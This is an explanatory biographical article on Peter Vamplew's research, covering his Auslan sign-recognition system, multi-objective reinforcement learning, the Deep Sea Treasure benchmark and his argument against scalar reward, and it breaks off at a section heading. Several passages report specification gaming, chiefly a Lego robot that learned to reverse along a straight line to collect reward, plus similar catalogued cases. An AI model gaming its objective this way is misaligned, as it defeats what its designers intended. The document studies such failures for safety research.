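# Peter Vamplew: career, multi-objective reinforcement learning, and the case for AI with several objectives

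## Education, posts and early research, 1991 to 2007

Peter Vamplew is a professor of information technology at Federation University Australia, on its Mt Helen campus in Ballarat, Victoria. His field is reinforcement learning (RL), a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Since 2008 he has helped establish multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the branch of RL for tasks whose objectives conflict. People who work on AI safety know him mainly for arguing that an AI aligned with human interests has to weigh several objectives explicitly. His Federation University staff profile, *Professor Peter Vamplew*, lists him as Associate Dean, Research, in the Institute of Innovation, Science and Sustainability, and as chair of the university's working group on AI in research.

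### Degrees and appointments

Vamplew has held academic posts at two institutions, one of which changed its name while he was there.

| Years | Post, degree or award | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2005 | Lecturer in computing | University of Tasmania |
| 1996 | PhD | University of Tasmania |
| 2005–2014 | Senior Lecturer | University of Ballarat |
| 2014–2023 | Associate Professor | Federation University Australia (successor to Ballarat) |
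| 2021 | Vice Chancellor's Award for Excellence (Research Excellence) | Federation University Australia |
| Since 2023 | Professor in Information Technology | Federation University Australia |

Vamplew's first degrees were a Bachelor of Arts and a Bachelor of Science with honours, but the university's pages differ on where he took them. The profile lists Federation University, while a second staff page, Federation University's *Vamplew, Peter (Prof)*, lists Flinders University in Adelaide. Flinders is almost certainly right, because Vamplew was already lecturing in Tasmania in 1991, more than twenty years before any university bore the name Federation. The profile could be right only if he had studied at one of Federation's forerunners and someone had relabelled the degree, which neither page mentions.

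The pages also differ on whether Vamplew is still an Associate Dean. The profile lists the post as current, while the second page includes it among the research leadership roles he held "previously". He has probably held two similar posts under different organisational structures, since the titles differ. The past post was Associate Dean (Research) for Science and Technology, and the current one is in the Institute of Innovation, Science and Sustainability.

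He was also Element Leader for the university's Collaborative Research Network, Deputy Director of its Centre for Informatics and Applied Optimization, and, for two terms, Acting Director of its Internet Commerce Security Laboratory. The 2021 award was for "world-leading research in the area of multi-objective reinforcement learning". It came from his employer, so it is better evidence of his standing at Ballarat than in the field.

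### SLARTI, a recogniser of sign language

Vamplew's doctoral thesis, *Recognition of Sign Language Using Neural Networks* (1996), dealt with Auslan, the sign language of the Australian Deaf community. His conference paper of the same year, *Recognition of sign language gestures using neural networks*, describes the design and test results of SLARTI, the system he built. He meant it as the prototype of a portable device that would turn signs into speech for hearing people who do not know Auslan.

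The signer wore a CyberGlove, which has 18 sensors that measure how far the joints of the hand and wrist bend. A Polhemus IsoTrak tracker added the hand's position and orientation relative to a fixed electromagnetic source. Vamplew considered cameras, which need no special equipment on the hand, but he would then have had to solve a hard computer vision problem before he could start on the signs. One glove can only capture one-handed signs, so he could not include the two-handed Auslan manual alphabet.

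Identifying a sign directly from a stream of sensor readings is very hard, so Vamplew split the problem into four features that linguists already used to describe signs: handshape, orientation, place of articulation (where the hand is relative to the body) and motion. He trained a separate neural network to recognise each feature. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the program gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples. Four small networks need less training data than one huge one. They also make it easier to add vocabulary, since a new sign is usually a new combination of features that the networks already recognise.

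Seven "registered" signers supplied the training examples. For handshape, each made four examples of each of 61 hand configurations, 1,708 in total. Vamplew then tested the networks on new examples from the same seven signers and on examples from three "unregistered" signers, who had supplied no training examples. The table shows the accuracy of the best network for each feature.

| Feature | What the network had to tell apart | Registered signers | Unregistered signers |
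|---|---|---|---|
| Handshape | 30 primary handshapes | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| Orientation | 15 combinations of palm and pointing direction | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Location | 16 places on or near the head and body, plus the space in front | 76.4% | 69.0% |
| Motion | 13 common movements, including none | 92.3% | 76.9% |

The registered figures flatter the networks a little, because Vamplew used that same test set to pick the best network for each feature.

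Location was the weakest part of the system's recognition, mostly because of the hardware. The tracker's source sat on a wooden desk behind the signer, so any shift in the chair changed every reading, and places on the face are close together and hard to tell apart. A short calibration routine had each signer move the hand as far as it would go in every direction. This raised average accuracy on location from 67.7% to 74.7% for registered signers and from 64.5% to 68.4% for the others.

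Motion posed a different difficulty because it unfolds over time. Vamplew first tried a recurrent network, which takes in the readings one moment at a time and keeps an internal memory. He then tried a much simpler method, summarizing the whole movement in eight numbers, such as the net change in position along each axis and the total distance covered along it, and giving those to an ordinary network. The simpler method scored 91.6% on registered signers, compared with 78.6% for the recurrent network.

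In the last stage, SLARTI combined the features of each sign into a list of seven: handshape, orientation and location at the start, the same three at the end, and one motion for the whole sign. A nearest-neighbour classifier compared this list with a stored list for every sign in the vocabulary and chose the closest. Vamplew decided against a fifth neural network here because it would have needed a great many examples and retraining whenever anyone added a sign.

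The simple measure of "closest" counts every mismatched feature equally. Vamplew also derived a second measure from the networks' mistakes on the training data. If a network often confused two handshapes, a mismatch between those two counted for less. He tried each measure with two kinds of stored list, one taken from the signers' recorded examples and one from the definitions in the Auslan dictionary.

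The final test used a vocabulary of 52 signs. With the simple measure and the dictionary definitions, SLARTI classified 79.4% of signs correctly for registered signers and 68.0% for unregistered ones. With the second measure, the same definitions gave 94.2% and 85.3%, slightly better than the recorded examples (93.3% and 81.4%). This is the paper's most useful result, because it means someone could add a sign to SLARTI by typing in its dictionary definition, without making new recordings. Vamplew also tried C4.5, a standard program that builds decision trees from examples, but its accuracy on unregistered signers never exceeded 70.5%.

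The system named 94% of signs even though it misplaced the hand about a quarter of the time. If the networks' errors were independent of one another, the figures in the table imply that all seven features would be right for only about 43% of signs from registered signers and about 23% from the others. The classifier must then have been recovering the right sign from a partly wrong description most of the time. It could do this because the features allow hundreds of millions of combinations and the vocabulary used only 52, so a description with one or two errors was usually still closer to the right sign than to any other. With a vocabulary of several thousand signs, more signs would have had similar descriptions, and accuracy would probably have dropped.

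The headline figures have other limitations. The ageing CyberGlove failed before Vamplew could finish, and he got final test data from only four of the seven registered signers. The 85% for new users therefore comes from only three people, whose individual scores ran from 82.7% to 88.5%, and it is the best result from four variants on the same test data. The signers also marked the boundaries of each sign with a switch in the free hand, so SLARTI never had to find where a sign began in natural signing. It also ignored facial expression and body language, which can change what a sign means. Vamplew wrote that the equipment was not portable enough for a real communication aid, and suggested using the system to help people learn Auslan.

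### Reinforcement learning and the robot that went backwards

SLARTI learned from examples in which someone had labelled each handshape with the right answer. Over the following decade, Vamplew moved towards problems in which nobody can supply the right answer in advance. The list of his research students in *Vamplew, Peter (Prof) - Research* roughly shows this shift. The theses from 1998 to 2001 are about neural networks for heart measurements, classifiers for sequences, and virtual reality. Those from 2007 and 2008 are about robot navigation, optimisation with two objectives, and reinforcement learning on Sony's robot dog AIBO.

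In reinforcement learning the agent finds itself in some situation, or state, and picks an action. The world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which in the standard version is a single number (a scalar reward). Then it picks again. The rule by which it chooses an action in each state is its policy. As Poole and Mackworth (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 12.1*, put it, the agent's goal is to maximise accumulated reward, usually with a discount on reward that comes later. Lecture notes from UNSW, the University of New South Wales, write the sum like this:

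r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This sum is the return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10, while the same reward for only five steps gives about 4.1.

The agent does not know in advance which actions lead to a high return, so it keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. Sarsa, one of the standard algorithms, corrects that estimate after every step:

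Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The agent took action a in state s, received reward r, landed in state s′ and chose its next action a′. The five letters s, a, r, s, a give the algorithm its name. The part in square brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the return and its previous one, and α (alpha) sets how much of that difference is added to the previous estimate. If the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another, its policy tends to improve.

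In 2004 Vamplew ran Sarsa on a robot built from Lego Mindstorms, a kit with motors, sensors and a small programmable computer. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which he presented at a conference in Hobart, he asked whether the kits were good enough for teaching students reinforcement learning. The robot did better on one of its two tasks than on the other.

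One task was to follow a line. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and Vamplew rewarded it for staying on the track. He expected it to drive forward and follow the path round its bends. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a catalogue of such cases, it instead learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, although it had no action for reversing.

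By the measure it had been given, the robot was doing very well. Take the numbers above and suppose that the robot earns 1 for each step on the line. A robot that wriggles back and forth on the straight for ever has a return of 10. A robot that drives forward and takes every bend perfectly also has a return of 10, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer going anywhere. And a robot that is still learning will not take every bend perfectly. If it loses the line at the first bend half the time, after five steps, and earns nothing more, its average return is about 7. Staying on the straight is then simply the better policy. (These numbers are only an illustration, but the argument does not depend on them.)

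Fourteen years later, in 2018, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna published *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced a master list of cases in which an AI system satisfies its objective as written but fails to do what its designer wanted. She offered the list as a resource for AI safety research and discussion. It includes the line-following robot, with Vamplew credited as the source. Other cases on the list are similar. A simulated bicycle rider that was rewarded for approaching a goal, but not penalized for moving away, learned to ride in circles. A robot vacuum cleaner that lost reward whenever its bumpers hit something learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind (2020), drew on the collection, which by then had around 60 cases, to argue for more principled work on how designers specify tasks.

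The Lego robot is good evidence that the problem can occur in a simple machine, since it had only three actions and used a textbook algorithm. It also shows that the reward can be at fault even when the learning works as it should, which is why the case belongs on Krakovna's list. The case is not evidence of how often this happens, because people send in the failures that amused or alarmed them, and nobody keeps a matching list of rewards that worked the first time.

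To fix this, Vamplew had to add a reward for the forward action itself. He could not use the more obvious fix, rewarding progress along the track, because the robot's sensors were too limited to tell where on the track it was. The robot could now earn rewards for both staying on the line and driving forward, but Sarsa accepts only one number per step. Someone therefore had to decide, before the robot had learned anything, how many points a forward move was worth compared with a moment on the line, and build that into the reward.

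## Establishing multi-objective reinforcement learning, 2008 to 2017

Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones that decision. At every step, the agent receives a vector reward, which is a list of numbers, one for each objective. The Lego robot might get (1, 1) for a forward move that kept it on the line and (1, 0) for a turn that did the same. The agent adds up the rewards for each objective separately, so its returns are also lists.

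With a scalar reward, any two policies can be ranked by their return unless they tie. When there are several objectives, each policy has a list of returns, and one policy may be better on some objectives but worse on others. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three sites. Suppose that site A yields 3 tonnes of copper and no zinc, site B yields 3 tonnes of zinc and no copper, and site C yields 1 tonne of each. No site beats another on both metals. Site A would Pareto-dominate a fourth site with 2 tonnes of copper and no zinc, meaning that A is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B and C.

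To choose from the front, somebody has to say how much a combination of results is worth. A utility function does this by turning the list into one number. The simplest kind is linear weighting, which multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds:

u = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the policy's expected returns on the two objectives, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. If copper sells for twice the price of zinc, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so site A scores 2 and each of the others scores 1.

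Linear weighting is convenient for learning because weighting the totals gives the same answer as weighting each reward and then adding. A designer can therefore apply the weights at every step and give the resulting number to Sarsa or any other standard algorithm. Vamplew had in effect done this when he added the forward reward to his Lego robot. In 2013, Roijers and colleagues found that linear weighting was still the most commonly studied approach in MORL.

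### Policies that no weights can reach

Vamplew already had some experience of Pareto fronts. His publication list, *A/Prof Peter Vamplew*, includes four papers on multi-objective optimisation that he wrote with Adam Berry between 2003 and 2006. Researchers in that field often search for a whole set of trade-offs. In a 2008 conference paper given in Auckland, *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, John Yearwood, Richard Dazeley and Berry argued that MORL systems should also aim for a set of policies that approximates the front. They showed that linear weighting is a poor way to find such a set because it cannot reach policies in concave parts of the front.

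The mine example shows why. Let w be the weight on copper and 1 − w the weight on zinc. Site A scores 3w, site B scores 3(1 − w), and site C scores 1 whatever w is. The better of A and B always scores at least 1.5, so no choice of weights selects C, even though it is on the Pareto front and an owner with customers for both metals might well prefer it.

Each policy is a point on a graph, with copper along one axis and zinc along the other. All combinations with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The best policy is the first point the line touches as it slides in from the far corner. If the front bulges outwards, changing the slope makes the line touch different points along it. If the front has a dent, the line touches a point on one side of the dent first, whatever its slope. Site C sits in such a dent. If it yielded 2 tonnes of each metal, it would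 lie beyond the line between A and B and have the highest score for any w between 1/3 and 2/3.

The authors tested the point on three new benchmark problems whose Pareto fronts they knew in advance, so they could check what a learning agent had missed. The geometry holds for any choice among points on a graph, so the experiments were mainly useful for showing that it affects learning agents in practice. The experiments could not show how often fronts have dents in real applications, because the authors had built the problems themselves.

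An obvious remedy is a curved utility function, such as copper multiplied by zinc, which an owner who needs both metals might prefer. C then scores 1 while A and B score 0. But Sarsa relies on rewards that add up over time, as they do with linear weighting, and these rewards do not. Suppose a truck brings in (3, 0) on Monday and (0, 3) on Tuesday. The total is (3, 3), worth 9, yet each day's load is worth 0 on its own, so an agent that learned from the daily values would assign no value to either trip.

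### Mixture policies and two kinds of average

The next year, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2009) found a way to keep linear weighting and still get results that it cannot reach directly. *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks* describes a method in which the agent first learns several ordinary policies, using different weights for each. At the start of each run, it picks one of them at random, with set probabilities, and follows it to the end. They proposed two ways of constructing these mixture policies, and reported that the mixtures matched users' preferences better than methods restricted to policies without randomness.

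If the mining company tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, its average yield is 1.5 tonnes of each metal, which beats site C on both. A biased coin gives any other point on the straight line between A and B. The 2013 survey contains a general proof, which joins up the neighbouring policies that linear weighting can find. If a policy lay beyond those joins, it would score best under some set of weights, and linear weighting would already have found it. So for every policy in a dent, some mixture does at least as well on average on every objective.

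This makes the 2008 result considerably less important. For a user who cares only about average results and does not mind random choice between policies, linear weighting finds all the policies needed. The survey's analysis is consistent with this. It shows that an algorithm has to find the full Pareto front only when the utility function is unknown in advance and may be nonlinear, and random choice is unacceptable.

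Choosing between policies at random is often unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues mention a system that chooses drug treatments by weighing symptom relief against side effects. A mixture of policies might give one patient full relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither. Both patients could reasonably object to their treatment, even though the average result looks excellent.

The question is whether to average before or after applying the utility function. Let R be the list of returns from a single run. Then there are two ways to score a policy:

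- Scalarised expected return (SER) is u(E[R]), the utility of the average result over many runs.
- Expected scalarised return (ESR) is E[u(R)], the average of the utility of each run.

The two are equal under linear weighting but can differ when the utility function is curved. The survey shows this with the mine numbers used here, taking copper times zinc as the utility.

| Policy | Result of a run | Average result | SER | ESR |
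|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between A and B | (3, 0) or (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 0 |
| Always choose C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Under SER the coin toss is better, and under ESR it is worthless, because every single run leaves the company without one of the metals. (In the survey the chance comes from the world rather than from the policy, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The right criterion depends on the problem. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, illustrate the choice with a commuter. SER fits if the employer is flexible about starting times, since early days can make up for late ones, but ESR fits if the employer fines every late arrival, since each journey then counts separately. ESR is harder to learn because the agent must keep track of what it has already collected in the run, which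 can affect the best next action. In 2013 Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on such problems that used ESR, though they thought it suited many real ones better.

### Deep Sea Treasure

By the end of the 2000s researchers had proposed several MORL algorithms, but hardly anyone had compared them rigorously. Vamplew, Dazeley, Berry, Dekker and Issabekov tried to change this with *Empirical Evaluation Methods for Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2011), in the journal *Machine Learning*. They separated algorithms that learn one policy from those that learn a set, proposed ways to test each kind, and described a suite of benchmark problems with known Pareto fronts.

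They used hypervolume to score a set of policies. With two objectives, this is the area on the graph that contains every point at least one policy in the set equals or beats on both objectives, down to a fixed reference point that is worse than all the policies. In the mine example, with a reference point of (−1, −1), sites A and B together cover an area of 7, and adding C raises it to 8. An algorithm that missed C would therefore score 7 out of 8. A set scores higher when its policies are good and well spread, and calculating the score requires no weights. However, the score depends on the reference point. With (−10, −10), missing C would lower it by only 1 out of 161.

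The best-known problem in the suite is Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid 10 cells wide and 11 deep, and moves up, down, left or right. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more distant ones are worth more. Every step gives a reward of −1 for time. The reward for treasure is 0 until the submarine reaches one. The run ends at that point, or after 1,000 steps if the submarine hasn't reached a treasure.

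The front can be worked out without a learning algorithm. It consists of the shortest route to each treasure, as *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. It has ten points, and *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) describes it as concave. According to *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), two of the ten policies are enough to cover every possible choice of weights. In the tests in *gTLO* (2022), a linear method converged to the two extremes of the front. If time has a high weight, the submarine takes the nearest treasure. As the weight falls, it switches at some point to the furthest one, without ever taking any of the eight in between.

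The 2011 paper compared linear weighting with thresholded lexicographic ordering, a method from 1998. This method sets a minimum for one objective, ignores any surplus above it, and then does as well as possible on the other. The submarine, for example, might be told to bring back at least a certain amount of treasure as quickly as it can. Unlike linear weighting, the method can find policies in the dent, and repeating it with different minimums produces a set of policies. *gTLO* reports that thresholded lexicographic ordering converged in 75,000 steps, against 1.25 million for the slowest method in its comparison, but notes that it required knowledge of the front, which is a large advantage.

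Deep Sea Treasure also suits this method unusually well. In 2012 Issabekov and Vamplew found that the method can fail when the objective with the minimum gives a reward before the end of a run. The submarine gets treasure only at the end, so this weakness does not appear if the minimum is on treasure.

Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, criticise the benchmark as too simple. They count 60 reachable cells and four actions, so a table of about 240 entries is enough to solve it. The benchmark is also deterministic. Their replacement adds fuel as a third objective and gives the submarine momentum, which raises the maximum number of state-action pairs to 355,740.

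Their criticism is fair if the benchmark is meant to stand in for real tasks, particularly for testing large neural networks. But a small problem with a known answer is well suited to checking whether an algorithm can find policies in a dent in the front. The many altered versions of the benchmark are a bigger problem. Some researchers changed the treasure values to make the front bulge outwards, so that linear weighting could find every policy on it. The 2018 paper on dynamic weights redesigned the map so that each treasure was the best choice for roughly 10% of weights. These versions have legitimate uses, but a good score on one doesn't show that an algorithm can overcome the difficulty Vamplew and his colleagues identified.

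### When one number is not enough

In their 2013 survey, Vamplew and Dazeley, with Diederik Roijers and Shimon Whiteson, both then at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed algorithms and also set out to establish when multi-objective methods are needed at all. They were responding to the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, which holds that maximising the expected total of a single scalar reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can always combine several objectives into one and use standard methods.

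The survey describes three situations in which this is impossible, impractical or unwise. In one, the weights are unknown during learning. For example, a city might plan its public transport to limit both delays and pollution, with the cost of pollution depending on a permit price that changes daily. Working out a new plan every day may take too long, so the city does better to compute a set of policies in advance and choose one when it knows the price.

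In another case, people cannot state their preferences as numbers. A new train line may spoil a beautiful view, or the decision may rest with a committee whose members disagree. The authors accept that the view could be priced, for example by measuring the fall in house prices, but they object that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives.

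The remaining situation is the one where the user's preferences are known but nonlinear. Rewards then no longer add up over time, as with the truck. What an algorithm should look for depends on whether chance is acceptable and whether the utility function is known in advance. The survey's analysis, which assumes SER, comes to this:

| Utility function | Random choice allowed? | Known in advance: find | Not known: find |
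|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Makes no difference | One ordinary policy | The policies that linear weighting can reach |
| Nonlinear | Yes | One mixture policy | The same policies, for mixing later |
| Nonlinear | No | One policy without chance, which may change over time | The full Pareto front |

The first two situations are compatible with the reward hypothesis, since a scalar reward would still exist in principle. They give practical reasons for using several objectives, often good ones. The nonlinear case challenges the hypothesis itself. Under SER, the coin toss between A and B can be better than A, B or C. No scalar reward can reproduce that ranking, because the expected total for the coin toss is the average of the totals for A and B, and an average cannot exceed both. A defender of the hypothesis would have to deny that SER with a curved utility function ever describes what somebody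 wants, which is hard to maintain given the example of the commuter with the flexible employer.

There is also a little evidence from engineering that the distinction matters. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. A 2012 study combined the two aims in a scalar reward and got acceptable results. A 2013 study tried several utility functions and found some better policies. The comparison covers only one machine, and the later researchers could build on the earlier work, but it shows that a method can produce acceptable results and still miss better trade-offs.

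### Steering and exploration

Under a mixture policy, the agent follows one policy for a whole run, which is awkward for a task that never ends, such as managing a battery. Shie Mannor and Nahum Shimkin had proposed an alternative in 2001, in which the user sets a target for the long-term average. When the running average drifts from the target, the agent switches to whichever policy will push it back. In the mine example, the company would move its equipment to B whenever it had too much copper, and back to A when it had too much zinc. The average would approach (1.5, 1.5) without any coin tosses.

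Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017), in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, developed two algorithms from this idea, w-steering and Q-steering. Both did substantially better than fixed deterministic policies. Q-steering significantly outperformed w-steering when the agent did not know which states it would keep returning to. They also showed a user a plot of the Pareto front and let the user move the target while the agent was learning, and they tested Q-steering on battery storage for a home with solar panels. Steering still targets the average result, so it does not help someone who needs every run to go well.

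Vamplew also worked with Dazeley and Cameron Foale on exploration, or how often a learning agent should try actions that do not currently look best. Their 2017 paper concerns softmax exploration, in which the agent is more likely to pick actions with higher estimated values. With vector rewards, each estimate is a list of numbers, so the designer first has to decide what counts as higher.

### Collaborators and research groups

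Dazeley was Vamplew's most consistent collaborator in this period. He was a colleague at Ballarat and co-wrote the papers of 2008, 2009, 2011 and 2013, as well as the later work on steering and exploration. He moved to Deakin University in Geelong afterwards. Foale first worked with Vamplew as his doctoral student, and their earliest joint paper, from 2007, is about how sound travels in first-person computer games. By 2015 he was a co-author of the work on steering.

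In Europe, the main links were with Amsterdam, through Roijers and Whiteson, and with the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) described an agent that chose its actions by hypervolume, the measure the 2011 paper had used to score algorithms. Madalina Drugan later edited a special issue of *Neurocomputing* on MORL with Vamplew and two others. It appeared in 2017 and included Vamplew's papers on steering and softmax exploration. That year Vamplew, Roijers, Dazeley and four others also presented MORL-Glue, a software suite of benchmarks.

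The network had spread widely by the time of the 2021 guide, whose 18 authors include Vamplew and Dazeley, a large Brussels group that Roijers had joined by then, and Conor Hayes, Enda Howley and Patrick Mannion of the National University of Ireland Galway.

In Australia, Vamplew, Dazeley and Foale worked together as the Federation Learning Agents Group (FLAG). The group later took a name that wasn't tied to one university, the Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Collective.

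## The argument that aligned AI needs several objectives, 2018 to 2023

In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and a group of prominent AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research on how AI would affect society. Vamplew was already working on MORL, and he came to think it suited the problem of making AI safe. He explains why in an interview, Federation University's *Safety in the spotlight as AI booms*. If he told a self-driving car only to get him to his destination as quickly as possible, it would drive too fast, break the law and probably burn more fuel than he wanted. He would rather give it a separate reward for each thing he cares about, with some guidance on how to trade them off. The more factors the system has to consider, he argues, the less chance it has of finding a loophole in which it does very well on one and badly on the rest.

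Vamplew turned this idea into a formal argument with Dazeley, Foale, Firmin and Mummery in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). Its subject is aligned AI, meaning AI that behaves in ways beneficial to people and consistent with their interests. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The ethical, legal and safety frameworks that people have proposed for constraining AI all involve several factors, and these can conflict.
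2. A designer can express each factor as a utility, a number for how well an outcome does on that factor.
3. Adding the utilities with fixed weights can rule out the best compromise.
4. So an aligned AI should keep the utilities as a vector and choose between vectors with a rule that need not be linear.

Vamplew and his colleagues call this multiobjective maximum expected utility. In standard maximum expected utility, the agent takes the action with the highest average score on a single scale.

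Premise 1 is easy to accept because the safest action may sometimes be illegal, and ethical theories disagree about particular cases. An AI built for the public has to obey the law and serve people who are not strict utilitarians, so it faces these conflicts even though a strict utilitarian, who thinks only total happiness matters, might see no real conflict.

Premise 2 is more doubtful. Vamplew has suggested writing an ethical system as a set of rules and using their output as one element of the vector. That works for rules about what an agent does, but less well for an instruction like "always be able to return to where you started", which concerns what the agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a scalar reward typically cannot express tasks of this kind. Using several rewards probably would not help, since each would still score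 only what happens. This gap matters because people often want an AI to keep its actions reversible.

### The care robot

The paper illustrates premise 3 with a care robot, which has to get a patient to comply with treatment while respecting the patient's autonomy. Suppose it has three options, with results between 0 and 1 on each objective. (The numbers and descriptions here are only illustrative.)

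| Action | Compliance | Autonomy | Score with weight w on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1: insist on the treatment | 1 | 0 | w |
| a2: leave it to the patient | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 0.5w |
| a3: remind and persuade | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.2w |

Many people would choose a3. It scores higher than a1 only if w is below 0.625, and higher than a2 only if w is above 0.714, so no value of w gives it the highest score. It comes closest at w = 2/3, where a1 and a2 both score 0.667 and a3 scores 0.633. As in the 2008 paper, the problem is that a3 lies in a concave part of the Pareto front.

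A non-linear rule avoids this problem. For example, the rule could require autonomy of at least 0.5 and then maximise compliance. That excludes a1 and makes a3 the best choice, because its compliance is 0.7 and a2's is 0.5.

The example is less decisive than it looks. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between a1 and a2 averages 0.75 on compliance and 0.5 on autonomy, which beats a3 on one objective and equals it on the other. Anyone who cares only about averages should therefore prefer the coin toss, and linear weighting can find both a1 and a2. But the coin toss would leave half the patients with no autonomy. The case for a3 depends on applying the requirement to each patient, which is the ESR view of the problem.

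The other reason is that a single number can also select a3, as long as it isn't a weighted sum. If each action's score is its compliance, minus 1 when autonomy is below 0.5, then a1 scores 0, a2 scores 0.5 and a3 scores 0.7. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a forum post by Vamplew's allies Ben Smith, Roland Pihlakas and Robert Klassert, lists non-linear combination into a single reward function as one way to handle several objectives. So the care robot example is a good argument against weighted sums, but it doesn't show that an aligned AI needs a vector.

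### Tasks with many steps

The care robot makes only one choice. In another forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that non-linear scores cause more trouble when a task has many steps.

Suppose the robot looks after a patient for a month, and the score depends on whether total autonomy over the month reaches a threshold. The score can't be settled early, because the total may reach the threshold and then fall below it again. Someone therefore has to keep the totals outside the agent and give it one reward at the end. The agent learns slowly because it gets no feedback until then. If chance plays a part, the agent also needs an augmented state, which includes the rewards collected so far. Vamplew and his co-authors argue that if the agent has to see those totals anyway, it might as well learn from them directly. An agent that receives only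 the final score is also limited to maximising ESR and can't maximise SER.

The complaint about slow learning is weaker than they suggest. A designer who tracks the totals can reward the agent at every step with the *change* in the score since the previous step. These changes add up to the final score, and a fall below the threshold produces a negative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general form of this method. But the method does not always produce frequent feedback. If the score is copper times zinc, the mining truck's first load still earns nothing and its second earns all 9 points.

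The point about SER is a real limitation of scalar rewards, but it doesn't apply to the care robot, where the patients need ESR. For such tasks, the authors have only the practical argument that an agent that has to track several objectives may as well learn about them separately. They also concede that MORL generally takes more computation than scalar RL, increasingly so as objectives are added, and that its software is less mature. They estimate that MORL made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research.

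### "Reward is enough"

The most prominent opposition to Vamplew's argument came from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be explained as ways of earning as much reward as possible. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recall where it put them, and social intelligence to bluff about where they are. Another example is an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might learn how tides move pebbles, build tools, persuade people to help, or found a corporation. Silver and colleagues suggested that powerful reinforcement learning agents could therefore lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad range of abilities that people have.

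One of the four authors was Richard Sutton, whose reward hypothesis the 2013 survey had challenged. Vamplew and his colleagues report that after they gave a talk on MORL in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew, Smith and ten colleagues answered in the 2021 preprint *Scalar reward is not enough*, which appeared in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* the next year. They accepted that scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, and for acquiring knowledge, but made a three-part technical case against it as a general account.

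Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues pointed out that linear combinations miss some policies. They added that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which the smallest gain on one objective outranks any gain on another. That is true when results vary continuously, but with a finite list of outcomes, a large enough weight on the first objective gives the same order. Silver and colleagues had also said that rewards can represent risk-averse utilities, which are nonlinear, so they may not have meant only linear weighting.

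The reply also argues that vector rewards make an agent more adaptable. If fuel becomes much more expensive, a self-driving car trained on one combined reward has to learn again, while a car with a set of policies prepared in advance, like the city's transport plans in the 2013 survey, can switch at once. This is the most convincing of the three arguments, because it holds even if a scalar reward could express any goal perfectly. However, the designers must have listed the right factors, since a car whose rewards never covered noise would not have learned to drive quietly.

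The last part concerns generality. Silver and colleagues preferred the scalar approach as more general and dismissed multi-objective learning as a specialised case. Vamplew and his co-authors argued that scalar reward is the special case, because a single number is a vector of length one. This is mathematically correct, but it settles little, since the more general formulation is not always more useful.

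Much of this argument misses what *Reward is enough* proposed. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from Sutton's, which concerns whether rewards can express every goal. Theirs is about which abilities emerge when an agent pursues any one goal in a rich enough environment. If collecting pebbles produced general intelligence, the fact that pebbles are a poor summary of what people want would not count against their hypothesis, though it would matter a great deal for safety.

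### Can one reward express every goal?

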